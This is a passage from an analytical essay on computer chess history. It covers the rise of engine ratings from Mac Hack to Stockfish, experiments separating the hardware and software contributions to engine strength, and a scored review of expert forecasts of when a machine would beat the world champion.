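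A fairer comparison is between the chess machines and the strongest earlier programs on any hardware. Mac Hack had a USCF rating of 1529 in 1968, Chess 4.7 had 2030 in 1978, Hitech had 2407 in 1988 and Deep Thought had 2551 soon afterwards. The best rating rose by about 50 points a year in both decades. Deep Thought led Hitech by 144 points, or about three years of progress at that rate, though both machines were on the same campus at the same time.

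Deep Blue also fits this line. Its performance in 1997 was about 415 points above Deep Thought's rating on the FIDE scale, or a little over eight years of progress at the usual rate, and it came about eight and a half years after Deep Thought's first tournaments. Even if Deep Blue was 350 points stronger than Kasparov, the top of the range that their six games allow, it would have been five or six years ahead of the line, still short of AI Impacts' threshold.

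So each machine was a large jump only over PCs, which took about a decade to catch up. Neither advanced the best computer chess by ten years.

### From beginner to superhuman

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play, from 1957 to 2006. The human range runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the record rating Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. Computers seem to have spent almost no time below this range, because the first program to play the full game was already about as good as a beginner.

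The starting date is the less well supported of the two. It comes from Moravec's graph, which puts a machine, probably Bernstein's program, at about 800 in 1957. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Coles's chart, also without a source, puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950. That rating cannot come from actual play, because no program could yet play a full game. Mac Hack was the first program to earn a rating in tournaments, in 1967. From then, computers took 30 years to go from the level of a good high-school player to winning a match against the world champion.

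The end date depends on what counts as superhuman. AI Impacts uses 2006 because Rybka 1.2 then had an SSDF rating of 2902, above both Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Carlsen reached later. It does not use Deep Blue's win in 1997, because winning a match does not imply having the higher rating.

The later date also has problems. Rybka's rating came from games against programs and Kasparov's from games against people, so the two ratings belong to different pools. The Swedish association had also lowered its whole scale in 2000 by twice Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov. Without that change, the list would have passed 2851 well before 2006. Rybka's rating did stay stable within its own pool, and in the July 2020 list it was 2908 from 933 games, with a margin of about 25 points either way.

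Results against people also suggest that commercial programs had caught up with the best players before 2006. Prost mentions that in 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title two years earlier, drew a match with Deep Fritz, with two wins each.

The 49-year figure also compares different kinds of computer. Bernstein's program ran on an IBM 704, one of the most powerful computers of its day, while Rybka was rated on a desktop machine. If the comparison is with the best play available at any price, the end date should be 1997 or soon after, making the crossing about 40 years. The year 2006 better marks when an ordinary computer was clearly stronger than any person. Because IBM retired Deep Blue after six games, nobody can say exactly when the best machine became clearly stronger than the best human.

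### Where engines stand now

Programs have kept improving since they overtook the best human players. Stockfish 11 topped the July 2020 list in SSDF (2020) with a rating of 3558, so the top rating had risen by an average of 50 points a year since 1997, the same rate as before. Progress slowed temporarily after 2008. In 2013, Grace found almost no improvement after 2008 on the lists she checked. In rebel13.nl's single-processor figures, ratings rose by 24 points a year from 2008 to 2013 and by 42 a year from 2013 to 2021.

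Stockfish has no single current rating. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in May on CCRL's blitz list for standard chess (CCRL, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The same group of volunteers runs both lists, which are for variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. The 264-point gap mostly reflects differences in the lists' scales and the opponents they include.

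Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, sets Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 and rates every other engine relative to it. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings no longer have a realistic human equivalent.

Thompson and colleagues give the best program of July 2021 a rating of 3547, which is 665 points above Carlsen's record. By the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. This is an extrapolation, because the program earned its rating against other programs. The program would almost certainly win the match, but whether Carlsen would score two points, five or none is unknown.

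### Why the winner changed so quickly

A steady rise in rating does not produce an equally steady change in results, because the expected score changes fastest when the two ratings are nearly equal. Suppose a machine gains 50 points a year on a champion whose own strength stays the same:

| Time | Machine's rating minus champion's | Machine's expected score per game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before they are equal | −500 | 0.05 |
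| 5 years before | −250 | 0.19 |
| 2 years before | −100 | 0.36 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 years after | +100 | 0.64 |
| 5 years after | +250 | 0.81 |
| 10 years after | +500 | 0.95 |

For most of the time before the first row, the champion wins nearly every game, so the machine's improvement doesn't show in the results. A rise from 1500 to 2000 is as large as one from 2600 to 3100, but a champion rated 2850 easily beats the machine both before and after the first rise.

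The change is even sharper in a match, because many games are combined into one result. In a six-game match with half the games drawn, a machine rated 100 points below the champion wins the match about 9 percent of the time, and one rated 100 points above wins it about 77 percent of the time. A machine improving by 50 points a year gains those 200 points in four years, while its expected score per game rises only from 0.36 to 0.64.

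Levy's 4–0 win over Cray Blitz in 1984 and his 4–0 loss to Deep Thought in 1989 show how abrupt this trend can look to one player. The two machines were about 290 points apart, roughly the gain expected between the matches at 50 points a year. If Levy's strength was halfway between the two machines both times, his expected score fell from 0.70 a game to 0.30. With no draws, each 4–0 result would have had a little under a one in four chance.

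## Faster computers or better programs: the engine experiments

To separate the effects of faster computers and better programs on the rise in chess ratings, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed. Ken Thompson did this with Belle in the late 1970s. Much later, hobbyists compared old and new chess programs, now usually called engines, at equal computing power.

### Belle against itself

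Thompson tested Belle against versions of itself that differed only in search depth. At each depth from three to eight plies, one version played 20 games against another that searched one ply deeper. According to Newborn, the three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By the rating formula, the deeper version was about 240 points stronger in the first pairing and 170 in the second. Each estimate has a standard error of around 90 points, so chance could explain the difference between the two figures.

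Thompson then matched every version from four to nine plies against every other, again for 20 games per pairing, making 300 games in total and 100 for each version. Grace reports that an extra ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Above 2000, a rating reached at about seven plies, each extra ply added less. Newborn did a similar study at greater depths and also found shrinking gains. The best programs of 1980 were rated around 2000, so builders were reaching the point where the gains began to fall.

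This test isolates the effect of depth better than any other from those years, but it only matched Belle against itself. Both copies have the same chess knowledge, so the one that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds, and more. A different opponent can exploit a weakness that extra depth does not fix.

Modern engines give an idea of how much self-play can exaggerate gains in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two measures of the gap between versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, a free engine. The gap was 631 points when Stockfish's developers played new versions against old ones, but 379 on the CCRL list, where each version plays many other engines. If self-play exaggerated Belle's gains by the same proportion, a ply was worth about 120 points rather than 200.

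### What a doubling of speed is worth

Researchers have stated the value of speed in points per ply, per doubling and per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so multiplying the gain per tenfold increase by 0.301 gives the gain per doubling. If another ply takes six times the speed, it costs about 2.6 doublings. On one scale, the main estimates are:

| Estimate | As stated | Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold increase |
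|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn's rule | 100 per doubling | 100 | 332 |
| Belle's self-play, below 2000 | About 200 per ply | 77 | 257 |
| Thompson and colleagues, line through many programs | 242 per tenfold | 73 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team | 200 per tenfold | 60 | 200 |
| Chess forums, as reported by Grace | 60 per doubling | 60 | 199 |

Newborn's rule implies a gain of about 250 rating points per ply if each ply takes 5.5 times the work. Belle's builders wrote in 1983 that the rule held from four to six plies, the range of the programs Newborn had observed, but that ratings rose more slowly at the greater depths they had tested. In 2005 Ken Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue's ordinary search in 1997 was 12 plies deep, but it also searched many lines much further and had far more chess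 knowledge than Belle.

Neil Thompson (not the Thompson who built Belle) and colleagues obtained their 242 points by fitting a line to the ratings of 31 programs. They note that this is close to the 200 points the Deep Blue team assumed when planning its hardware, but that team was estimating what one machine would gain from more speed. The 31 programs also differed in their evaluation functions and search methods, and the later ones were generally better in both, so some of the 242 points came from better programs rather than more speed.

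Levy and Newborn's attempt to confirm the value of a ply has the same flaw. They found that from 1978 to 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace finds this implausible because it would mean that better software added almost nothing in eleven years. Most of those programs were also rated above 2000, where Belle's results predict smaller gains.

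### Why the gain per doubling falls

In a test of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, versions that searched different numbers of positions played one another. These are some of the gains from doubling the number of positions per move:

| Positions per move | Elo gained |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
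| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

Hippke found the same pattern in Stockfish 8, released in 2016. Doubling the speed added about 300 rating points at very low speeds, but only about 30 after some ten doublings. A rule such as "60 points per doubling" therefore holds only over a limited range of speeds. Self-play probably exaggerates these gains too, but it would not easily explain why they shrink so steadily.

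Programs of the period were spread widely along such a curve. At three minutes a move, Mac Hack would have examined about 1,800 positions, Chess 4.5 about 270,000 and Belle about 29 million. The Houdini figures make it likely that doubling the speed helped Greenblatt more in 1968 than it helped Hsu thirty years later, though they don't apply directly to the older programs, because a modern engine plays much better for the same number of positions examined.

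The average program gained 120 points from the Swedish association's new computer in 2008, and Grace used this gain to estimate the value of speed on recent hardware. From the CCRL ratings, she estimated that each doubling of processors was worth 30 to 60 points and the move to a 64-bit operating system about 30. Because the new computer had four cores, these estimates leave between 0 and 30 points for its doubled processor speed, well below the 60 quoted on chess forums.

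### Old engines on new computers, and the reverse

To measure how much progress came from hardware and how much from software, someone has to run old and new programs on both old and new machines. Around 2009, in *Hardware vs Software*, a forum member called bob proposed taking the best program of 2000 and the best of 2009, running each on hardware from both years, and playing all four combinations against the same opponent. He would not have been surprised if the old program on the new machine beat the new program on the old one. Another member insisted on using the best engine of each year, since comparing an early and a late version of one program would show only how much that program had improved.

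In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for a similar test and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing one. He wanted to separate the effects of bigger computers, better software, and software better suited to bigger computers. A programmer who expects an engine to search a million positions per move makes different choices from one who expects it to search a thousand. If researchers compare an old and a new engine only on a fast machine, they will count that adaptation as a general improvement in software.

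Christiano therefore proposed two measurements. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing power until the two play equally well. This shows how much the software improved at the task the old engine was written for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more computing power until it catches up. This also captures the adaptation. In Christiano's made-up example, the new engine needs 1 percent of the old hardware to match the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The software would then have become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level.

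He also wanted the new engine limited to the amount of memory the old machine had, and opening books and endgame databases removed, since some were made using large computers. A third engine would be used to check the head-to-head results.

### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had already covered much of the first measurement. Hippke had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines, whose known ratings set the scale. He then matched the number of positions searched to the speeds of old processors. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 2850, which was Kasparov's level. By this estimate, a home computer running 2016 software could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

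Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486 in this trial. He estimated an error of about 20 percent in the computing estimates and up to two years in the dates. He also gave the engine about 1 GB of memory, far more than a 486 had. He thought a realistic amount of memory would change the result by less than a year, but he did not test that.

Comparing the result with the Swedish list gives a rough rate of improvement from software alone. Mephisto Genius 2.0 led that list at the end of 1993 with 2235 on a 486 running at 50 to 66 MHz. The faster 486 might have added 40 to 70 points. That leaves a software gain of about 560 points in 23 years, or 24 a year, roughly half the usual rise in ratings. The two ratings come from different scales, so the total gain could easily be off by 100 points or more.

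Others have compared engines directly at equal computing. In *Computer Chess Progress*, a forum thread from about 2016, fierz reported a match between Stockfish 7 and Ruffian, a strong engine from 2002. Stockfish won 974–26 on an old laptop at one second a move, which the match software converted to a lead of 604 rating points. The CCRL list implied a gap of about 612 points for the same versions, although fierz estimated that CCRL games allowed about 100 times as much computing. If programmers had adapted Stockfish mainly to fast machines, its lead should have been smaller on the laptop.

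These comparisons give the following rates for software alone:

| Engines compared | Years | Gain at similar computing | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 2.0 and Stockfish 8 | 1993–2016 | About 560 | 24 |
| Ruffian and Stockfish 7 | 2002–2016 | 604 | 43 |
| Rybka 1.1 and Komodo | 2006–2013 | 256 | 37 |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 379 | 47 |

Grace's figures for Rybka and Komodo come from CCRL ratings with the same number of processors. All these gains came after 1993, and most came after Deep Blue. They show that software can improve by around 40 points a year when many people work on it, but not that it did so in the 1970s.

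### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

For Christiano's other measurement, Hippke gave an old engine more computing. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. He also gave the newer engine less computing. When Stockfish 3 searched 10 million positions a move, Stockfish 13 needed only 375,000 to match it, a factor of about 27. The two factors are nearly the same, which suggests that adaptation to faster machines mattered little over those eight years, but the factor of 27 comes from only ten games.

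Hippke then compared this with the improvement in hardware. A good desktop processor in 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from an eightfold increase in speed, or 63 per doubling. The 189 points are half of the 379-point gap on CCRL and 30 percent of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests. He concluded that computing power accounts for 30 to 50 percent of progress in computer chess.

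That conclusion overstates the role of hardware. The 379 and 631 points compare the two versions at equal computing, so they already measure software alone. The total progress from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 computer to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer also includes the gain from hardware. With the CCRL gap, the hardware share is

189 / (379 + 189) = 33 percent.

Hardware's share is 23 percent when calculated from the self-play gap. Counting doublings instead avoids the rating scales. Hardware supplied three doublings and the 32-fold difference in software was worth five, so hardware contributed three out of eight, or 38 percent.

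Hippke ran these games at 30 seconds or less. He thought the result would also hold at slower speeds but did not have time to check.

The test also measures a newer kind of programming. Since version 12, released in September 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the gain over version 11 at roughly 130 points. Christiano had wanted an engine from before that change. Subtracting 130 points from the CCRL gap raises the hardware share from 33 to 43 percent.

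### Rebel 6 and the problem of lopsided matches

Eight years is a short interval, so Hippke also looked for an engine from the 1990s. He and Christiano had both thought of Fritz, but versions from before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software. He used Rebel 6 instead, through an adapter that Rebel's author, Ed Schröder, had made. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in an overnight run, so the run could not measure the gap between the two engines.

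Hippke later rented a server with enough processors to play 1,911 games. Rebel 6 drew 18 of them, all with White, and won none, which put it 941 points behind Stockfish 13, plus or minus 63. Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 under similar conditions, so Rebel 6's rating was 2689. Its rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2415, so Hippke attributed 274 points to faster hardware, or 23 percent of the total gain of 1,215.

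This percentage is much less reliable than one would expect from the number of games. Rebel's 2415 rating came from games played at about three minutes a move, while the settings Hippke gives for the new games allowed about 2.1 seconds. He counted the increase in computing as 200-fold, but a processor 200 times as fast, working for 1/86 of the time, does only a little over twice as much work per move. Much of the apparent 274-point gain may therefore come from the difference between the two rating scales.

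The Swedish association also lowered its ratings by 100 points after Rebel received its 2415 rating in 1996. On the later scale, Rebel would be rated about 2315, and the same calculation would put hardware's share at 28 percent.

A match that limited Stockfish's computing was more useful. Rebel 6, searching 16 million positions a move, was about equal to Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, which is 800 times fewer. That means efficiency doubled about every two and a half years over some 25 years. Hippke had not yet measured how much more computing Rebel would need to equal Stockfish 13 at full speed, so the effect of adaptation over this longer interval remains unknown.

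### Could programmers have done it earlier?

Programmers in 1994 may have needed faster computers as well as better ideas to develop Stockfish 8, even though it can run at the speed of a 486. In a reply to fierz, one forum member objected that Stockfish owes its strength mostly to fine tuning and to huge numbers of very fast test games, which the old computers could not have played. If so, some of what these experiments count as software progress depended on better hardware.

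The number of games needed supports this objection. When half the games are drawn, it takes about 10,000 games to distinguish a change worth 5 points from chance. At a minute a game, that takes one processor a week. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. If each test took 10,000 one-minute games, a year's testing would take a single core about 190 years.

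Programmers in the 1990s made do with much smaller tests. The same forum member found a paper that called a method promising after it won a 40-game match 24–16. Two equal programs would produce a score at least that lopsided about a quarter of the time if none of the games were draws. Jon Dart, who wrote an engine, recalled running a set of test positions overnight because his computer could not play enough games in that time to be useful.

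Another participant, Kai Laskos, thought the earlier programmers had been sloppy, since they too could have played very fast games, even with searches of only one ply. He had a point. A third participant recalled that people had expected clever tricks and chess knowledge to make the difference, and that at tournaments around 2005 they were still talking about creative ideas rather than endless tuning. But a slow computer may spend most of a tenth of a second preparing to search, so its programmer would have learned less from fast games.

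The shares of progress credited to hardware and software therefore depend on what is being measured. Hippke's trials measure how well a finished program runs on an old computer. To find out how good a program people could have written in 1994, one would have to limit the developers, as well as the program, to 1994 machines.

Engines that use neural networks depend even more on hardware. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network, would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a level Stockfish 8 reached with half the computing. The network is also trained beforehand on computers that nobody had in the 1990s.

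Papers from 2026 give newer figures for software progress but do not repeat Christiano's test. *Chessformer* reports that Stockfish gained 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, and that a new network of about the same size made Leela over 100 points stronger. *PAWN* gives ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. These gains belong to the era of learned evaluation and are little help in explaining how Hsu or Slate made progress.

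### Half or 88 percent?

Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess to hardware, though the estimates were very noisy. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the disagreement comes from how they did the calculation.

Hernandez and Brown describe Grace's method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). She took estimates of the gain from each doubling of hardware, worked out how much Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) should have added, and credited the rest to software. They note that this takes a good deal of judgment. For example, if ratings rise by 50 points a year, computing doubles every two years and each doubling adds 60 points, hardware accounts for 30 points a year, or 60 percent. If each doubling adds only 30 points, hardware's share is 30 percent.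 If each doubling adds 60 points but takes 18 months, its share is 80 percent.

Neil Thompson's group instead fitted a line to the ratings and the number of positions each program searched per second. The 88 percent is the line's R², a measure of how closely the points follow it. It is a share of the differences between programs, not a share of the progress over time. To get something closer to Grace's figure, multiply the yearly growth in computing, 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, by the gain per tenfold increase:

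0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 points a year.

That is about 90 percent of the total of 37.6 points a year. This figure and the 88 percent rely on the same fitted line, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The difficulty is that computing and the date rose together. In the group's data, the year alone explains 88 percent of the variation in computing power. Suppose a tenfold increase in speed is really worth h points and software adds s points a year. If computing grows by exactly 0.14 a year on the logarithmic scale, a line fitted to ratings and computing will have a slope of

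h + s / 0.14.

The same fitted line, with a slope of 242, could result from h = 242 and no software progress, or from h = 120 and s = 17, with hardware and software each contributing about 17 points a year.

The paper's supplement contains a test that partly avoids this problem. It compares the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in computing, instead of comparing two rising trends. A tenfold increase is then worth only 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing explain just 3 percent of the variation. This test has its own weakness. Successive programs often had different builders, and noise in the individual ratings can hide a real effect. The authors also point out that programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. Still, the choice of estimate makes a large difference to the split:

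| Elo per tenfold increase | Points a year from computing | Remainder of 37.6 | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242, fitted line | 34 | 4 | 90% |
| 200, Deep Blue team | 28 | 10 | 74% |
| 93, changes between programs | 13 | 25 | 35% |

The group argues that more computing power causes better play, citing engineers' tests and the large sums owners have paid for faster machines. Belle's results support this, but the effect could still be smaller than 242 points. In its conclusion, the group also credits computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which include the adaptation Christiano wanted to separate.

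The measure of computing power also includes some software improvements. If a programmer finds a faster way to list legal moves, the program will search more positions per second on the same computer, and this appears in the fitted line as more computing power.

Even with perfect measurements, the split could depend on the order of the steps. Hippke's trials can fill in four combinations, though the ratings come from different scales and the Rebel figure on modern hardware is the weakest:

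| | Computer of about 1994 | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | 2850 | 3400 |

Hardware accounts for 274 points (28 percent) of the 985-point total gain if the faster computer comes first, and 550 points (56 percent) if the better program comes first. In these figures the newer engine gains twice as much from the faster machine as the older one does, and there is no rule for deciding which engine's gain to count as the contribution of hardware.

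### The years up to 1997

Belle's were the only direct tests done before Deep Blue's victory. The Deep Blue team's rule dates from 1995. The fitted line covers 1957 to 2019 but doesn't separate the effects of faster computers and better programs, while the Stockfish and Rebel trials mostly measure improvements in programs after the mid-1990s. None of these studies ran a 1960s program at the speed of a 1990s machine.

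The record of those years at least sets an upper limit on how much speed can have contributed. In 1968 Mac Hack searched about ten positions a second and had a rating of 1529. In 1997 Deep Blue searched 200 million a second and performed at about 2875 on the FIDE scale, or around 2960 on the USCF scale by Hsu's estimate of the difference between the two. The gain was about 1,430 points over 7.3 tenfold increases in speed, or 196 points per tenfold increase. The same calculation from Belle's performance in 1983 to Deep Blue's gives 193 points.

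These figures are calculated as if all of the improvement came from speed. If better programming contributed anything, a tenfold increase in speed added less than about 195 points on average. Newborn's rule would have predicted a gain of over 2,400 points from 1968 to 1997, so it cannot hold for the whole period. The Deep Blue team's figure of 200 points would mean that transposition tables, singular extensions and Benjamin's year of work on the evaluation added nothing. The 195-point limit is approximate, since Deep Blue's rating comes from six games and Mac Hack did more work to select each position it searched.

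If Belle's gain is reduced to 120 points a ply to allow for self-play, a tenfold increase in speed is worth about 155 points, and speed accounts for roughly 80 percent of the rise in rating from Mac Hack to Deep Blue. If a tenfold increase is worth 93 points, the figure from the supplement, speed accounts for a little under half. The higher figure seems more likely for the early years, when programs searched few positions and each doubling of speed probably added more points.

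Chess computers also got faster at an unusual rate in this period. From Mac Hack to Deep Blue, the number of positions they examined per second grew by about 79 percent a year, compared with 38 percent in Neil Thompson's longer series. Part of the increase came from general improvements in chips, and the rest from supercomputers and purpose-built chess circuits.

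## What experts forecast and what happened

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In a talk he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after that deadline.

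Sources disagree about when the ten years began. Simon and Newell published the talk the following year in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and AGIRecord's web page *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, which quotes the chess forecast in full, counts from 1958. A chess expert, in a recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, dates the speech to 1956 and says he laughed at the forecast because he had read about the chess program it was based on and "knew too much about chess". A difference of a year hardly matters for a forecast that was wrong by thirty years, but it does for later forecasts that missed by only three or four.

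The forecasts also leave room for argument about which event would fulfil them. A computer beat the reigning champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 1997, but none has held the title, because FIDE does not award titles to machines. Read literally, Simon and Newell's exception about the rules would excuse them completely. In *Re*, an email written five months after the match, Crocker (1997) argued that the forecast had still not come true, because IBM had tuned Deep Blue to play one man and it would probably have failed against others in the qualifying rounds. Most forecasters seem to have had a match in mind, so the 1997 result is the fairest test.

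Other early forecasts were nearly as optimistic. According to *Computers and Chess*, some of the first chess programmers predicted in 1959 that a computer would be world champion before 1970. In 1968 McCarthy told Levy that a program would beat him in a match within ten years. This was an easier target, but it took 21 years. Papert, who at first wanted to bet on five years, would have been wrong by about 15. Both errors may be slightly overstated, because Levy played no match against a leading machine between 1984 and 1989 and might have lost one sooner.

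### What Dreyfus claimed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of this optimism. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people think in three ways that a digital computer's language leaves out. They keep things at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought that only two could do without these abilities. Important progress in the other two, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

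The summary sets no date and mentions no game, though Dreyfus counted chess among the harder activities. Critics have since attributed to him a more specific forecast, that clever search on faster machines could never produce a champion. In the popular version, he said computers would never play chess well at all. His defenders reply that he was criticizing the programs of 1965. The summary doesn't support that defense very well, because it calls for a different kind of computer, not just better programs.

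Deep Blue was a digital computer with none of the three human abilities, so its win counts against Dreyfus's claim as applied to chess, but not against his account of how people think. In 1979 Levy still said that good strategic moves needed a kind of sixth sense, which programs lacked. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *AI prediction case study 2* treats Dreyfus as a forecaster, but his claim had no date, so its error can't be measured in years.

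Papert answered Dreyfus in a long draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. The chapter "Liars?" discusses whether Simon had hidden the difficulties or implied that his prediction had nearly come true.

### Levy's changes of mind

Levy made forecasts about computer chess for almost thirty years, and his expectations changed a lot over that time. In 1973 he wrote that he would win his bet in 1978 and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was right, since he first lost a match to a program in December 1989. But he also doubted that a program would become an international master before 2000, and he dismissed a computer world champion as science fiction, citing the lack of conceptual progress in more than two decades. By the end of 1988, Deep Thought was playing at international master level or better, although it could not receive the title.

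By 1979 he had reversed his opinion. In an *Omni* interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that a computer would eventually be a "really outstanding and terrifyingly good world champion". He expected computers to become perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade and to overwhelm the best players by sheer calculation.

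Levy was far too optimistic about hardware. He said the top programs of 1979 searched up to two million positions a move. At three minutes a move, Deep Thought searched about 126 million in 1989, only 63 times the 1979 figure, and Deep Blue searched about 36 billion in 1997, 18,000 times that figure. His conclusion was still correct, because a champion-level machine needed much less speed than he had imagined.

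Levy (1984) predicted in the magazine column *The intelligent gamer* that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994, partly because programs had already beaten grandmasters at blitz. Deep Thought won such a game in 1988. Around 1984, Levy also predicted that microcomputers would take five to eight years to overtake Belle and Cray Blitz, according to World of Spectrum's *Chessboard Champ*. The leader of the SSDF list passed Belle's rating of 2203 between 1990 and 1993, so this forecast was about right, allowing for the different rating pools.

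Levy (1986), in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, plotted the performance ratings that programs achieved against human players each year and fitted a straight line. In 2005 he told the Computer History Museum that the line had reached the world champion in 1997 and was "spot on". But Phelps and Whitley (1993), in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, give the projected year as 1994, citing Levy and Newborn's 1991 book. The 1993 account is more reliable because it was written before anyone knew the right year.

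Levy does not seem to have trusted his own line. In 1989 he predicted that a program would defeat the world champion in 2014. Before Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, Levy said that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he, Levy, would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the first game and won the match 4–2. Levy later estimated that Deep Blue had been 150 to 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov at the time. Even if no games were drawn, a gap that size would have given Kasparov between a one-in-eight and a one-in-five chance of winning all six.

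He also expected Kasparov to win in 1997. He had heard that IBM was adding a lot of chess knowledge, but he said that years of "people predicting progress faster than it came" had conditioned him.

### Builders and champions

At the 1982 North American computer chess championship, several participants discussed when a computer might become world champion. Newborn thought it could happen within five years. Valvo said about ten, and the Spracklens, a couple who wrote commercial chess programs, said fifteen, which was exactly right. Ken Thompson thought it would take more than twenty years to write a program that would beat everyone. A few people said it would never happen, but the most common view was that it would happen by 2000 or shortly after.

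Thompson's forecast looks five years too late if judged by Deep Blue's win. But it may have been right about when computers would beat all comers, which is harder than winning one close match. Kramnik still drew with Deep Fritz in 2002.

Two years later, a panel of experts at an ACM conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

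In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way". Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*). In a 1989 interview translated by the chess historian Edward Winter, Kasparov still said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He thought no program could match human intuition and imagination.

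By contrast, Berliner, who was building Hitech, forecast that computers would outplay the world champion within four years, according to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989). A newspaper report from the month before, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess* (Papers Past), gave his forecast as three years and wrongly said he was in charge of Deep Thought. COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (February 1990) quoted Jim Adams of the ACM, who also said four years.

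Hsu's team expected its next machine to search a billion positions a second, over 1,300 times as many as Deep Thought, and to reach a depth of 14 or 15 plies. If strength kept rising with speed as it had before, the machine would be rated about 3400, some 800 points above Deep Thought. The team thought that, with other planned improvements, the machine could prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

Deep Blue in 1997 searched 200 million positions a second and performed at roughly 2960 on the USCF scale, about 440 points below the projection. The team had assumed that a 1,333-fold increase in speed would add 800 points, or 256 points for each tenfold increase. At Deep Blue's actual speed, that rate gives a rating of about 3220. About 180 points of the shortfall therefore came from a slower machine than planned, and the other 260 from a smaller gain in strength than the team had assumed for that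 speed. The 260-point figure is especially rough because Deep Blue's rating rests on only six games.

The forecast overestimated the machine's strength, but it predicted more than was needed to beat Kasparov, so this error did not by itself make the date wrong. Most of the delay came from building the machine. The team expected it to play its first game in 1992, but its chip was not ready until 1995.

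Kasparov told the team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He argued that the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's weaknesses. He did that in the last two games of the 1996 match, against a machine a tenth as fast, but could not repeat it a year later.

### The scores

In this table, "too early" means the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" means it came after. The event is a match win over the world champion unless the claim is about another event.

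| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Date implied | Date reached | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Champion within ten years | 1967 | 1997 | 30 too early |
| 1959 | Early chess programmers | Champion before 1970 | 1970 | 1997 | 27 too early |
| 1968 | McCarthy | Program beats Levy within ten years | 1978 | 1989 | 11 too early |
| About 1969 | Papert | Program beats Levy within five years | 1974 | 1989 | 15 too early |
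| 1973 | Levy | No program is an international master before 2000 | 2000 or later | 1988, in strength only | At least 11 too late |
| 1982 | Newborn | Within five years | 1987 | 1997 | 10 too early |
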